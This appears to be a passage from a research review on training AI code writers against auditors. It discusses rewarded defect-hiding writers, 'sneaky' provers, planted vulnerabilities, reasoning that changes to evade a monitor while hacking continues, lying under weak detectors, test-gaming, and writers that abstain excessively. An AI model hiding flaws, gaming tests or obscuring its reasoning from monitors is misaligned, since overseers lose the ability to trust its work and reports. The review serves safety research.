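Training used 3,609 tasks, about nine-tenths of them from APPS and the rest from MBPP and HumanEval+. Each of the 80 rounds trained the writer for 75 GRPO steps with the auditor frozen, then the auditor for 75 steps with the writer frozen. After each round, a controller scored the pair on held-out tasks using the outcome values from the toy example, which run from 1.0 for a clean pass to −1.0 for a silent failure. An answer that ran past the length limit counted as 0.

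The controller did not train the models on these values directly. It used them to choose among eight reward tables, one of which set both models' rewards for the next round. A correct program always earned the writer 1, and the other entries varied:

| Reward table | Writer abstains | Wrong, caught | Wrong, missed | Auditor's catch / false alarm | Success chance needed if the auditor is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
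| Default | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 / −1 | 0% |
| Medium abstention | 0.2 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 / −1 | 11% |
| High abstention | 0.55 | −1 | 0.1 | 1 / −1 | 50% |
| Strict on caught bugs | 0.1 | −1.8 | −0.2 | 1 / −1 | 25% |
| Lenient on caught bugs | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.35 | 1 / −1 | 0% |
| More auditing | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 1.7 / −0.55 | 0% |
| Fewer false alarms | 0.1 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.75 / −1.7 | 0% |
| Silent failures penalised | 0.1 | −1 | −0.55 | 1 / −1 | 42% |

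The last column, calculated from the writer's rewards, is the chance of success above which submitting a program earns more than abstaining if the auditor never reports anything.

Detection raises this threshold. If s is the chance that a program is correct and c the chance that the auditor catches a wrong one, then under the default table submitting earns on average

s + (1 − s)(0.1 − 1.1c)

and abstaining earns 0.1. With c = 0, submitting pays however poor the program is likely to be. With c = 50%, it pays only when s is above 38%, and with certain detection only above 55%. An auditor that catches more bugs should therefore lead the writer to decline more tasks, even if its programming doesn't improve.

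The controller chose tables by Thompson sampling, a method for trying several options while learning which works best. For each table, it kept an average score that gave more weight to recent rounds, then drew a random number from a bell curve centred on that average. The curve was wider for tables it had rarely tried recently. The table with the highest draw set the next round's rewards, so the controller often chose tables with high average scores while still sometimes trying those it had rarely used.

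The three main comparisons all used the same number of GRPO steps per round. The first kept the default table throughout. The second, called fixed-binary, also trained both models, but with simpler rewards. The writer got 1 for correct code and 0 for anything else, and the auditor got 1 for catching a bug or leaving correct code alone. The third trained only the writer, with the same 1-or-0 reward.

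On 200 held-out tasks, with eight attempts at each, 61.9% of attempts ended in a wrong submission before training. After training with changing rewards, the share fell to 28.6%. It was 59.8% with the default table, 60.8% with fixed-binary rewards and 62.2% when the writer trained alone. Agarwal and colleagues call wrong submissions hallucinations and report a 52% reduction relative to the default table, the best of the three comparisons.

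Each figure comes from a single training run. The published confidence intervals account for the choice of test tasks but not for variation between runs, which can be large in reinforcement learning. The gap of 0.31 is wide, but a few repeat runs would show how reliably the method produces it.

### Better code or fewer submissions

A writer can reduce its wrong submissions by writing better programs or by declining hard tasks. To tell these apart, Agarwal and colleagues took the final writer and blocked it from abstaining, so that it had to attempt every task. Setting the results beside those for the untrained model separates the two effects approximately:

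| Writer | Held-out tasks | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, wrong submissions | 61.9% | 85.25% |
| Trained, forced to attempt everything, failures | 58% | 85% |
| Trained, free to abstain, wrong submissions | 28.6% | 56.75% |

On the held-out tasks, better problem-solving accounts for about four percentage points of the improvement, and abstention accounts for the other 29. On LiveCodeBench, which was not part of the training mixture, the trained writer fails as often as the untrained one when it can't abstain, so essentially all of the improvement comes from abstention. These comparisons are rough because the first and third rows count wrong submissions among all attempts, while the middle row counts failures among forced answers. The improvement in problem-solving could be somewhat larger if the untrained model also abstained or ran out of space on some tasks.

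The writer learned which tasks to decline. When forced to attempt the ones it had declined, it failed 86% of the time on the held-out set and 99% on LiveCodeBench, well above its overall failure rates. If answers that ran out of space were rare, it declined about 34% of the held-out attempts and 29% of the LiveCodeBench tasks. It solved a little over half of the held-out tasks it attempted and about a fifth of those on LiveCodeBench. A person using such a writer would see fewer bad programs, but most of its LiveCodeBench submissions would still be wrong.

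Declining tasks loses some correct solutions, since the writer would have solved about one in seven of the held-out tasks it declined. On LiveCodeBench, the fixed-binary writer submitted wrong code on 84.0% of tasks, compared with 56.75% for the writer trained with changing rewards, but it also solved more tasks overall. The difference in solved tasks must be small, because the fixed-binary writer could have solved at most 16% of tasks, and the other writer solved about 15% when it had to attempt all of them.

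Under the study's scoring, the pair trained with changing rewards did worse on LiveCodeBench than the fixed-binary pair, the untrained models and the writer trained alone. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution on unfamiliar tasks. The scoring values also contribute, because a caught bug earns 0.5 and an abstention only 0.1. If a program is sure to be wrong, submitting it scores better than abstaining whenever the auditor would catch the bug more than 73% of the time. This seems to conflict with the stated aim of preferring abstention to wrong code.

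The scoring may also overcount catches. The study describes running the auditor's assertion on the writer's program but not checking it against a correct program, so an assertion with a wrong expected output would apparently count as a catch. In a separate trial, the writer received the auditor's assertion and could revise its code. Revision corrected 10 programs and broke 13 for the pair trained on changing rewards, compared with 15 corrected and 4 broken for the fixed-binary pair. A pair that submits fewer wrong programs therefore doesn't necessarily have an auditor whose reports help with repairs.

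### Where the abstention came from

In the comparison runs that rewarded the writer with 1 or 0, abstaining earned no more than failing, so those writers had no reason to learn to abstain. Part of the gap in wrong submissions therefore comes from this difference in rewards. Agarwal and colleagues also tried training the writer alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining. That writer abstained on 97.5% of the held-out attempts and solved 1.5%, and it abstained on all 400 LiveCodeBench tasks.

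That outcome is poor even by the run's own rewards, under which attempting a task has a higher expected reward than abstaining whenever the chance of success is above 10%. GRPO's rescaling may explain it. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a hard problem fail and the eighth abstains, for a reward of 0.1. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards within the group, so the abstention has an advantage of about 2.65, the same as a correct program with a reward of 1 would have in its place. On problems the writer can't yet solve, GRPO therefore reinforces abstaining as strongly as it would reinforce success. The research that Agarwal and colleagues review includes several other cases in which a fixed reward for abstaining led to near-universal refusal.

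There is no comparison with a writer trained alone, with a penalty for each wrong submission and a moderate reward for abstaining. This comparison is possible because the training system already identifies which programs are wrong. If that writer also abstained selectively, the auditor would not be needed to explain the result. Four of the eight reward tables give the writer a reason to abstain even if the auditor never reports anything, so some of the caution could be a response to the tests instead of the auditor.

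In the run with the default table, the auditor was abstaining 99.7% of the time when checked after round 46. With almost no chance of detection, this table rewards the writer more for submitting than for abstaining on every task, and the writer's wrong submissions stayed near 0.6. Agarwal and colleagues say this fits their theory's prediction that a more reliable writer leaves the auditor with too little to find.

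The held-out results fit that explanation only partly, since about 60% of attempts were still wrong at the end of the run. The writer may have improved more on its training tasks, which the auditor also learned from. But the default rewards also discourage a weak auditor from reporting bugs. The auditor loses 1 for a false alarm and 2 for an unusable assertion, but nothing for staying silent about a defective program. If 60% of programs are defective, and an auditor catches 30% of the defects, raises false alarms on 20% of correct programs and writes an unusable assertion 10% of the time, it would average −0.15 by reporting and 0.02 by staying silent, so it could stop reporting while many bugs remained.

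### Did choosing the rewards matter?

The controller chose among its eight reward tables almost at random, so it is doubtful that its choices produced the gain that Agarwal and colleagues credit to them. Over 80 rounds it used each table between 8 and 11 times, and an even split would have been 10. Its final average scores for the tables ranged only from 0.260 to 0.278, while the random draws that decided between them had a standard deviation of at least 0.3.

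Rotating through different rewards could still help. A table that penalises silence can get an auditor to report bugs again after another table has made it too cautious, which fits the idea of changing the rewards to keep the writer and auditor out of a bad state. If rotation helps in this way, varying the rewards matters more than using an algorithm to search for the best ones. Runs that switched tables in random order would test this, as would runs that kept one of the other seven tables fixed. The study's fixed comparisons cover only the default table and the 1-or-0 rewards.

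Switching less often worked better. With total training held nearly constant, 40 longer rounds produced a better pair than 80, and 160 shorter rounds produced a worse pair than 80. Agarwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the models need time to adapt to each table before the controller can judge it. These were also single runs.

Another experiment paired writers and auditors from eight stages of the main run and scored all 64 combinations. Averaged over the auditors, the score rose from 0.049 with the untrained writer to 0.242 with the final one. Averaged over the writers, it rose early in training, from 0.043 with the untrained auditor to 0.197 with the auditor from round 22, then levelled off and ended at 0.173. The final writer scored 0.176 even with the untrained auditor, so its caution persisted without the auditor it had trained against. Training the 7-billion-parameter writer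 with a 3-billion-parameter auditor also worked, with a final score of 0.17.

None of these runs directly tests the inspection game's main prediction, that a harsher penalty for the writer reduces auditing but doesn't change the quality of the writer's work. The rewards changed too often to isolate the effect of any one of them, and the auditor read every submitted program, so it couldn't save effort by skipping some. A commenter on Hazan's post suggested testing the stability argument by continuing to train a pair that performs well while holding the rewards constant. If performance then declined, and changing the rewards again restored it, that would be much better evidence that the changes keep the pair performing well.

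## Training auditors against writers rewarded for hiding defects

When a writer learns to avoid bugs or to decline hard tasks, its auditor has fewer mistakes to learn from. Developers can keep the auditor's training difficult by adding a second writer that they don't intend to deploy and rewarding it for defective code that passes review. ATGen had to search a model's ordinary mistakes for ones that its auditor missed, but a writer rewarded for hiding defects can learn to produce such mistakes.

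### BugLab edits working code

*Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair* (Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt, 2021) describes BugLab, an early version of this arrangement built at Microsoft Research. One model, the selector, makes a small edit to a working Python function, and another, the detector, must find and undo the edit. The selector's edits are limited to using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments, and changing an operator or a common constant such as 0 or True. The detector also sees unedited functions.

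The training objective is

max over S, min over D, of E[ L(D, s_e) ], with e drawn from S(·|s)

where S is the selector, D is the detector, and s_e is the function s after edit e. The loss L is high when the detector fails to find and undo the edit. Trying every possible edit to find the hardest one would take too long, so the selector learns to guess it. The selector proposes five edits for each function, the detector trains on them, and the selector then learns to imitate the edit that gave the detector the most trouble.

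Allamanis and colleagues tested detectors on random edits to code from unseen packages and on 2,374 real bugs of the same kinds that developers had fixed. They also checked whether the detectors accepted the fixed versions. The table gives percentages for one of the two network designs they tried:

| Source of the training bugs | Random edits found and undone | Real bugs found and fixed | Fixed code accepted |
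|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of random edits | 62.4 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| New random edits throughout training | 69.4 | 21.2 | 47.5 |
| Learned selector | 69.6 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| Learned selector, with harmless variations added | 70.3 | 26.4 | 32.6 |

The learned selector raised the share of real bugs that the detector found and fixed by three percentage points, but it also increased false alarms. The detector wrongly reported a bug in about two-thirds of the fixed functions, compared with about half after training on new random edits. When Allamanis and colleagues examined 1,000 of the best model's warnings about popular packages, only 19 pointed to real bugs.

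Some of the selector's "bugs" changed nothing, which may have contributed to this. Suppose a correct `median` checks for an odd-length list with `len(xs) % 2 == 1`. Changing `==` to `!=` breaks the function, but changing it to `>=` has no effect, because the remainder is always 0 or 1. BugLab never runs the code, so it counts both edits as bugs. The selector's training favours edits that are hard to identify as bugs, and an edit with no effect is very hard to identify as one.

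### Helpful and deceptive provers

Related work trains a model to write solutions that a weaker model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) credit Anil and colleagues (2021) with first connecting prover-verifier games to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The 2021 experiments used toy problems. Kirchner and colleagues, at OpenAI, used language models from the GPT-4 family, but only on grade-school mathematics, not code.

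In their game, a large model called the prover writes a worked solution, and a smaller model called the verifier scores how likely it is to be correct. The prompt tells the prover to be either helpful, which earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, or "sneaky", which earns reward for wrong solutions that convince it. A solution counts as correct if it reaches the problem's known answer. Each round trains a new verifier on solutions from the original prover and all earlier rounds, then trains a new prover against that verifier.

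Kirchner and colleagues mainly wanted to make solutions legible, meaning that people could check them. They gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. A prover trained only to reach correct answers became very accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge with each round. By the end, they were about as legible as the untrained model's and much more often correct. The prover trained only for correctness still solved more problems than the helpful prover. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by keeping solutions checkable a "legibility tax".

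The contractors also became worse at recognising the sneaky prover's wrong solutions as training went on, which suggests that flaws selected to fool a small model can fool people too. Kirchner and colleagues describe the pilot study behind this result as potentially flawed. They suggest having a sneaky prover plant mistakes for training critics, which contractors did by hand for CriticGPT.

Verifiers with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's training compute became harder to fool over the training rounds, but a verifier as large as the prover did not. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, although they could not rule out poor training settings as the cause.

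Training went worse when the reward rule put the prover's role first, so that a helpful prover earned nothing for convincing the verifier of a wrong answer. This may be because the two roles developed distinct styles, which would let a verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics. An auditor of code could take the same shortcut.

### An exploit decides whether the defect is real

*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to security flaws in real web applications. The team, at Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses an exploit, a scripted attack on the application, as the adjudicator. This avoids BugLab's problem with harmless edits, because an edit with no effect creates no flaw to exploit.

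Before training, the researchers prepared places in each application where they could introduce a known class of weakness. They kept a place only if an existing exploit succeeded against the weakened version and failed against the original. The main experiments used seven weakness classes and 60 places in one application, a bookmark manager called Grimoire. The writer receives one of these places, a weakness class and a working patch for an ordinary development task, so it doesn't look for new vulnerabilities. It has to add the weakness in a way that looks like routine work.

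Each patch must first pass an execution gate F, which is 1 if the patch applies, builds, passes the existing tests, completes the task and produces the assigned exploit result, and 0 otherwise. The exploit must succeed against a defective patch, and every exploit must fail against a correct one. The writer therefore can't earn reward by breaking the program or by submitting a patch that only looks dangerous.

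Preparing the exploits in advance also prevents the writer from setting its own test for success. If it wrote both the patch and the exploit, its easiest strategy would be a check that always reported a successful attack.

A static analyser would have been a less reliable basis for rewards. In a sample of 600 patches, it flagged 35 of the 191 that no exploit could attack and missed 19 of the 409 that an exploit could. If rewards had depended on the analyser, about 8% of the patches accepted as vulnerable would have had no working exploit.

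A successful exploit also shows where the flaw is. Suppose a patch removes the check that a user is allowed to edit a bookmark. The exploit logs in as an ordinary user and tries to change someone else's bookmark. If it succeeds, a tracer records the function where the request entered, the database operation it reached, and the path between them. These become the correct answers for an auditor that has to locate the flaw, so nobody has to label the code by hand.

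### What the writer and the auditor earn

The writer's reward is

R_writer = F · (1 − q)

where q measures how well four frozen auditors did on the patch. Auditor j reports a confidence pⱼ in the correct verdict and, in some experiments, a location. Then

q = average of pⱼ · ℓⱼ

ℓ = ½ · (1 if both ends of the path are right, otherwise 0) + ½ · (similarity of the reported path to the real one)

When the patch is correct or the auditor gives only a verdict, ℓ is 1. In other cases, a writer can gain even if the auditors notice a flaw, as long as they point to the wrong place.

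Using confidence instead of a yes-or-no vote gives the writer more to learn from. Suppose all four auditors wrongly approve two patches, with an average confidence of 10% that the first is defective and 40% that the second is. A vote would give the writer the same reward for both patches, but this rule gives it 0.9 for the first and 0.6 for the second.

The auditor's reward is

R_auditor = (1/π) · (s(p) − λ · FP) + w · V · ℓ

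s(p) = ½ · (1 − (1 − p)²)

Here p is the auditor's confidence in the correct verdict, and π is the share of training cases with that verdict, 0.7 for defective and 0.3 for correct. FP is 1 for a false alarm, and V is 1 for a defective patch. The weight w is 0.5 when the auditor must locate the flaw and 0 when it gives only a verdict. Training adjusts the penalty λ to try to keep false alarms to 10% of correct patches.

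Most training patches are defective, but dividing by π keeps the auditor from gaining an advantage by flagging every patch. Ignoring the location term and the small penalty λ, an auditor that flagged every patch with full confidence would average 0.5, the same as one that approved every patch. A perfect auditor would average 1. Overconfidence also lowers the auditor's reward. An auditor that always reported 50% would average 0.75, more than one that was always certain but right only 65% of the time.

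The writer also produces the correct patches, which make up 30% of the training cases. If they came from another source, the auditor could learn to recognise the writer's style instead of the flaw, as a verifier might with a sneaky prover. The writer also gets a reward when auditors mistake its correct patches for defective ones. The auditor therefore trains on harmless code that looks suspicious, while CriticGPT and ATGen were trained on little or none.

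A successful exploit is strong evidence that a patch is flawed, but a patch labelled correct has only withstood the prepared exploits and may have other kinds of flaw. A person who reviewed 60 such patches without knowing the label found 2 that arguably weakened security, both in ways the exploits did not cover.

### Four writers and four auditors

When a single writer trains against a single auditor, the writer can end up repeating one trick, so Pahwa and colleagues trained four of each. All eight are adapters, small sets of extra weights added to the same frozen language model. Only one auditor is used after training.

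In each round, two writers receive the same task and place in the code and face the same frozen auditors. Two auditors then review the same patch. Each model's advantage is its own reward minus its peer's:

A₁ = R₁ − R₂ and A₂ = R₂ − R₁

A writer's advantage is its reward minus a baseline, which is the average reward of its peers. If two writers receive rewards of 0.68 and 0.32, their advantages are 0.36 and −0.36. Subtracting the baseline removes the effect of conditions that would raise both rewards, such as code where defects are easy to hide or a weak group of auditors.

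How much this helps depends on how strongly the rewards of peers are correlated. For m peers with correlation ρ, the variance of the advantage, relative to subtracting one overall average, is

(1 − ρ) · m / (m − 1)

The measured correlation was 0.60, so the formula predicts that two peers reduce the variance to 0.80 of its original value. The experiments gave 0.77.

Comparing two attempts by the same model, as GRPO does with a larger group, reduced the variance even more, to 0.44. Yet it produced a worse auditor, with 62.4% balanced accuracy on unseen applications, compared with 64.8% for the peer method. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective patches that the auditor flags and the share of correct patches that it approves. Pahwa and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the variety of cases. With the same number of patches to build and test, each model saw 500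 different cases under the peer method but only 250 when it attempted every case twice. Doubling the number of patches for the repeated attempts raised balanced accuracy to 64.4%, so the main benefit of comparing peers seems to be that it covers more cases with the same number of patches.

Every 50 rounds, the system replaces the weakest member of each group, taking into account how much the members differ. Without this selection, accuracy fell to 63.6%, and the number of runs that collapsed into a trivial or repetitive strategy rose from 1 in 12 to 5 in 12. Copying a strong member worked almost as well as mixing and mutating weights.

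An auditor's training reward is a poor measure of its progress, because it also rises when the writers stop improving. Pahwa and colleagues therefore tested each side against versions of its opponent from the start of training. The writers' success rate at getting valid defective patches past the early auditors rose from 19% to 37%, while the auditors' balanced accuracy against the early writers rose from 62% to 89%. The writers' success rate against current auditors stayed near 14%, which is consistent with both sides improving.

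### Accuracy on unfamiliar applications

The main test used four applications that the auditor had never seen, written in programming languages other than Grimoire's. For each application, Pahwa and colleagues prepared 100 pairs of similar patches, one defective and one correct. The auditor, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, judged each patch by reading it and the affected files, without running any code. Always giving the same answer would score 50%.

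| Auditor | Training application | Unseen applications |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 61.4% | 55.9% |
| Supervised training on public security data | 74.0% | 59.3% |
| Trained against frozen writers | – | 60.8% |
| One writer and one auditor, trained together | 81.0% | 61.4% |
| Full method | 87.0% | 64.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, weights fixed | 71.2% | 60.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8, the much larger commercial model in the last row, had a growing list of lessons in its prompt. Without the list, it scored 58.9% on the unseen applications. The trained auditor's lead is much larger on the application it was trained on than on the unseen ones. The flaws in the unseen applications also came from the same kind of pipeline as the auditor's training data, which gave it an advantage over a general-purpose model.

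Averaged over at least twelve training runs, the full method improves on supervised training by 5.5 percentage points. Training against frozen writers keeps 1.5 of those points, although Pahwa and colleagues conclude that the gain vanishes. The frozen writers probably also lacked variety, because all four adapters began as copies of the same model. One adapting pair scored only 0.6 points higher than the auditor trained against frozen writers, so adaptation may do little without a varied group of opponents.

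With a balanced accuracy of 64.8%, the auditor still makes about 35 mistakes in every 100 judgements when half the patches are defective. It classified both patches correctly in 41% of the pairs. With its threshold set to flag 10% of correct patches, it caught 53.0% of the defective ones, compared with 42.4% after supervised training alone. Those rates would give a balanced accuracy of 71.5%, so the threshold used for the 64.8% result was evidently not the best one for these applications. At realistic bug rates, most of the auditor's alerts would still be false.

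Superficial features of the patches could explain some of the auditor's success. A simple classifier that used the size of each patch and counts of changed conditions and security-related names scored 57.9%, which beat chance by more than half as much as the auditor did. But it classified both patches correctly in only 11.8% of pairs, so the auditor learned something beyond those features.

### Finding published vulnerabilities

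A separate experiment tested whether the training helps the auditor find flaws that nobody planted for the test. It used VulnGym, a benchmark built from published security advisories. The auditor, now a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, searched a whole code repository for the place where an attack enters and the operation it reaches. It had to name the right file and come within five lines for both.

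The untrained model found 7 of 172 advisories, the model with supervised training found 10, and the fully trained auditor found 23, or only about 13%. The auditor found 19 of the 110 easiest advisories, 3 of the 31 of medium difficulty, and 1 of the 31 hardest. The strongest published agent found 7 of the hardest 31.

The auditor improved most at finding where an attack could reach a given dangerous operation, the task where the exploit's labels should help most. It named the right file for 17 of 43 hard targets after training, up from 4 before. GLM-5.2, another language model, named the right file for 13 with the same agent software. The trained auditor also named many wrong places, with a precision of only 9.3%.

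Training on more varied applications also helped. Training on Grimoire alone led to 18 of the 172 advisories. Adding six applications and five classes of business-logic flaw, such as letting a user skip a required step, brought the total to 23. In the experiments on patches, the same additions raised balanced accuracy on unseen applications from 64.8% to 67.6%, mainly because the auditor got better at detecting missing permission checks.

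The exploits also limit what the auditor can learn. Each one confirms a single kind of weakness, so the kinds covered are fixed before training starts, and adding one requires a new exploit. The writer learns new ways to hide known kinds of weakness but never invents a new kind. The training also leaves out flaws that appear only after a particular sequence of steps and flaws spread over several commits, each of which might look harmless alone.

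### Planting bugs to train a better programmer

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), from Meta, trains one model both to insert bugs into software repositories and to repair them. The aim is an agent that can keep improving its programming without people writing its practice tasks, and the paper presents this as a step towards agents that surpass human programmers. Pahwa and colleagues, by contrast, train their writers only in order to train a reviewer.

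The bugs still have to be hard enough for the model to learn from them. When the prompt simply asked it to insert bugs, the model made superficial one-line changes that provided a weak learning signal. More elaborate instructions worked better. Training on newly generated bugs also produced a better agent than practising repairs on bugs saved from earlier rounds. This resembles the advantage of adapting writers over frozen ones, but the better agent had also practised inserting bugs, which may have helped.

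Because both roles share the same weights, anyone who deploys the repairer also deploys a model trained to insert bugs. The same is true in the mathematics experiments, where the helpful and sneaky provers are one model given different prompts. By contrast, BugLab discards its selector, and Pahwa and colleagues can discard the writers' adapters. This separation matters more when the goal is safer code.

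### Do planted defects resemble natural ones?

An opponent learns to plant defects that are hard to find, whether or not they are common. Swapped arguments made up 23.8% of the bugs that BugLab's selector planted, but only 11.9% of the real bugs. Wrong constants were over three times as common among the planted bugs as among the real ones, and wrong comparison operators were less than half as common. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the selector's bugs are "hard to find, but not necessarily realistic". Such bugs are a poor match for an auditor that will mostly review accidental mistakes.

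Scores on planted bugs can also greatly overstate how well an auditor finds real ones. BugLab's best detector handled 70.3% of the random edits correctly but only 26.4% of the real bugs, even though both sets contained the same broad kinds of error. Allamanis and colleagues found that detectors that improved on random edits often improved on real bugs too. Planted bugs may therefore be good enough for comparing two auditors, but they can't show how many real bugs either would find.

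VulnGym is the best evidence that the AWS auditor's practice on planted flaws carries over to real ones. A smaller test used 30 patches reconstructed from published security fixes. The trained auditor flagged 19 of them and one given only supervised training flagged 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The result also doesn't show how often the auditor would flag similar harmless patches.

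None of these tests includes mistakes that a language model made while trying to write correct code, which may differ from both planted flaws and published vulnerabilities. Pahwa and colleagues warn that when a writer and a reviewer come from the same model family, the writer tends to introduce the weaknesses that the reviewer is least able to catch. Their own writers and auditors share a base model, so training might help the auditor catch some of these weaknesses, but they did not test the auditor on accidental errors.

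Planted defects represent the threat more closely if the concern is a writer that hides flaws on purpose. In that case, the flaws an auditor is likely to miss matter more than common mistakes, and a writer trained against the auditor searches for those flaws. The AWS auditor reached 62.3% balanced accuracy in a test with defective patches from a writer trained in a separate run. That writer had learned from the same kinds of weakness and exploit, so a more capable writer that could choose any flaw could be much harder to catch.

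## When fewer detections do not mean fewer bugs

A writer can learn to hide bugs even if nobody intends to reward that. A penalty for detected bugs shrinks whether the writer makes fewer bugs or the auditor catches a smaller share of them.

Let b be the share of programs that are defective and d the share of those that the auditor detects. If every detection costs the writer the same and there are no false alarms, then

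expected penalty ∝ b · d

silent failures = b · (1 − d)

Suppose that one program in five is defective and the auditor catches 60% of the defective ones. The writer can halve its penalty in two ways:

| | b | d | Detections | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Half as many bugs | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Half the detection rate | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

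The writer earns the same reward in the last two rows, but silent failures halve in one and rise by 75% in the other. A developer who only counts detections sees 6% in both cases. About 4% of the code that the auditor did not flag is defective in one case and 15% in the other, so carefully checking 100 unflagged programs would probably be enough to tell the two cases apart.

For small changes, the reward favours lowering whichever of the two rates is easier to move. Cutting the bug rate b by one percentage point lowers the penalty by 0.01 × d, and cutting the detection rate d by one point lowers it by 0.01 × b. At the start of the example, a one-point cut in the bug rate lowers the penalty three times as much as a one-point cut in the detection rate. On hard tasks, where most programs are wrong and the auditor misses most of the bugs, cutting the detection rate lowers the penalty more.

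### Putting a monitor's verdict in the reward

*Monitoring reasoning models for misbehavior and the risks of promoting obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reported an early case in coding tasks. A monitor read the reasoning that a model wrote before its answer, and training penalised reasoning that showed a plan to cheat. The reasoning changed so that it no longer triggered the monitor. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, Zhou and Tao (2026) say the finding shows that visible evidence of a behaviour can disappear faster than the behaviour.

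Zhou and Tao then ran a follow-up on short Python problems with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model. One visible test per problem set the reward, and two more tests stayed hidden. They counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test and failed a hidden one. Training also penalised high scores from a monitor of the model's reasoning, either a full version or a cheaper one. Each version had three runs that differed only in their random seed. The table gives percentages of the programs at the end of training:

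| Monitor and run | Median monitor score | Passed the visible test | Hacks | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, run 1 | 0 | 57.8 | 15.6 | 42.2 |
| Full, run 2 | 0 | 94.5 | 93.8 | 0.8 |
| Full, run 3 | 0 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 3.1 |
| Cheaper, run 1 | 0 | 93.8 | 93.0 | 0.8 |
| Cheaper, run 2 | 0 | 43.8 | 13.3 | 30.5 |
| Cheaper, run 3 | 0 | 43.8 | 9.4 | 34.4 |

The monitor's score could not distinguish a run with 9% hacks from one with 94%. The visible test was misleading, because the runs full of hacks passed it most often. Only the hidden tests identified the better runs. Before training, both monitors had passed a check that they could separate hacks from honest programs, so a good score on existing data did not ensure that they would work in training. A third monitor, which read the model's internal activations, scored best on that check. In training it was applied at a different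 point in the text, where its score was close to zero from the first recorded step, and all three of its runs ended with at least 95% hacks.

Three runs per monitor are too few to show how often training goes wrong, and the better runs might have deteriorated if training had continued past 120 steps. The penalty also compared each response only with other responses to the same problem, which made a near-zero score easy to reach. An auditor that proves bugs with tests is harder to evade than these monitors, since rewriting the reasoning doesn't change what the program does. The writer could still shift towards bugs that the auditor's tests tend to miss.

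### When fixing pays better than evading

Training against a detector sometimes produces better behaviour. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studied when this happens, using questions about facts given in the prompt instead of code. A true answer was valued at 1, an undetected lie at 2 and a detected lie at −1. If the detector catches a lie with probability d, lying scores 2 − 3d on average, which is higher than the score for a true answer only when d is below a third.

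Models trained with GRPO lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detector initially caught less than about 70% of lies. That catch rate was measured on the original dataset. Training made the lies that the detector missed more common, so the detector caught a much smaller share of the model's lies. When the detector initially caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the trained model's answers were lies.

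A strong KL penalty, with an honest model as the reference, also pushed lying towards zero, even when the detector caught around 70% of lies. Models trained with DPO lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates, probably because they learned from fixed pairs of answers and had little chance to discover what the detector missed. RLAC also uses DPO, but its writer produces new programs every round, so DPO may not limit lying as well there.

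Honesty was easy in that experiment because the true answer was in the prompt. A writer may not know how to fix its bug. It could decline the task, as the writer did in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, but if the reward discourages that, lowering d may be the only way it can increase its reward. An evasion works until the auditor learns to catch it, and RLAC's frozen auditor was detecting fewer bugs within three rounds.

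### Adversarial Reward Auditing

One response is to search for evasions in advance, using a model that nobody will deploy. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, do this in two stages. In the first, a language model called the Hacker tries to get high scores from a frozen reward model R by exploiting its flaws. The auditor is a small classifier that reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The Hacker's reward is

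R + λ · log A

so it gains from a high score and loses when the auditor is suspicious. A KL penalty keeps its responses plausible. The second stage freezes the auditor and trains a fresh model on the reward

R · A^γ

With γ = 3, the setting for code, a response keeps 73% of its reward if the auditor assigns a 90% probability that it is genuine, and less than 1% if that probability is 20%.

The coding tasks allowed a model to write a general solution or to game the visible tests. The table gives the percentage of programs that gamed them, as judged by GPT-4:

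| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Reward model alone | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 4.2 | 60.8 | 35.8 | 21.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 56.9 | 32.3 | 18.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.6 | 55.2 | 31.4 | 16.2 |

The auditor cut gaming by around two-thirds and did better than using the same Hacker data to repair the reward model, but gaming was still more than four times as common as before reinforcement learning. The share of problems solved on held-out tests rose by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points compared with training on the reward model alone, so most of the programs that stopped gaming the tests were apparently still wrong. This is still some improvement, because wrong programs are easier to notice when they don't game the tests.

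Beigi and colleagues also found that cheating spread between domains. Training a Hacker only to game code raised its rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy, from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy alone raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detection carried over less well to code. An auditor trained on code had an AUC of 0.84. AUC is the probability that an auditor ranks a random genuine program above a random exploit, and 0.5 is chance. Auditors trained on sycophancy and on overlong answers had AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.55 on code. In the second stage, the sycophancy auditor still reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while the code auditor reduced it to 19.6%. Since 0.58 is close to chance, some of the sycophancy auditor's effect may come from weakening the reward in general.

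### Rewards for reports that find nothing

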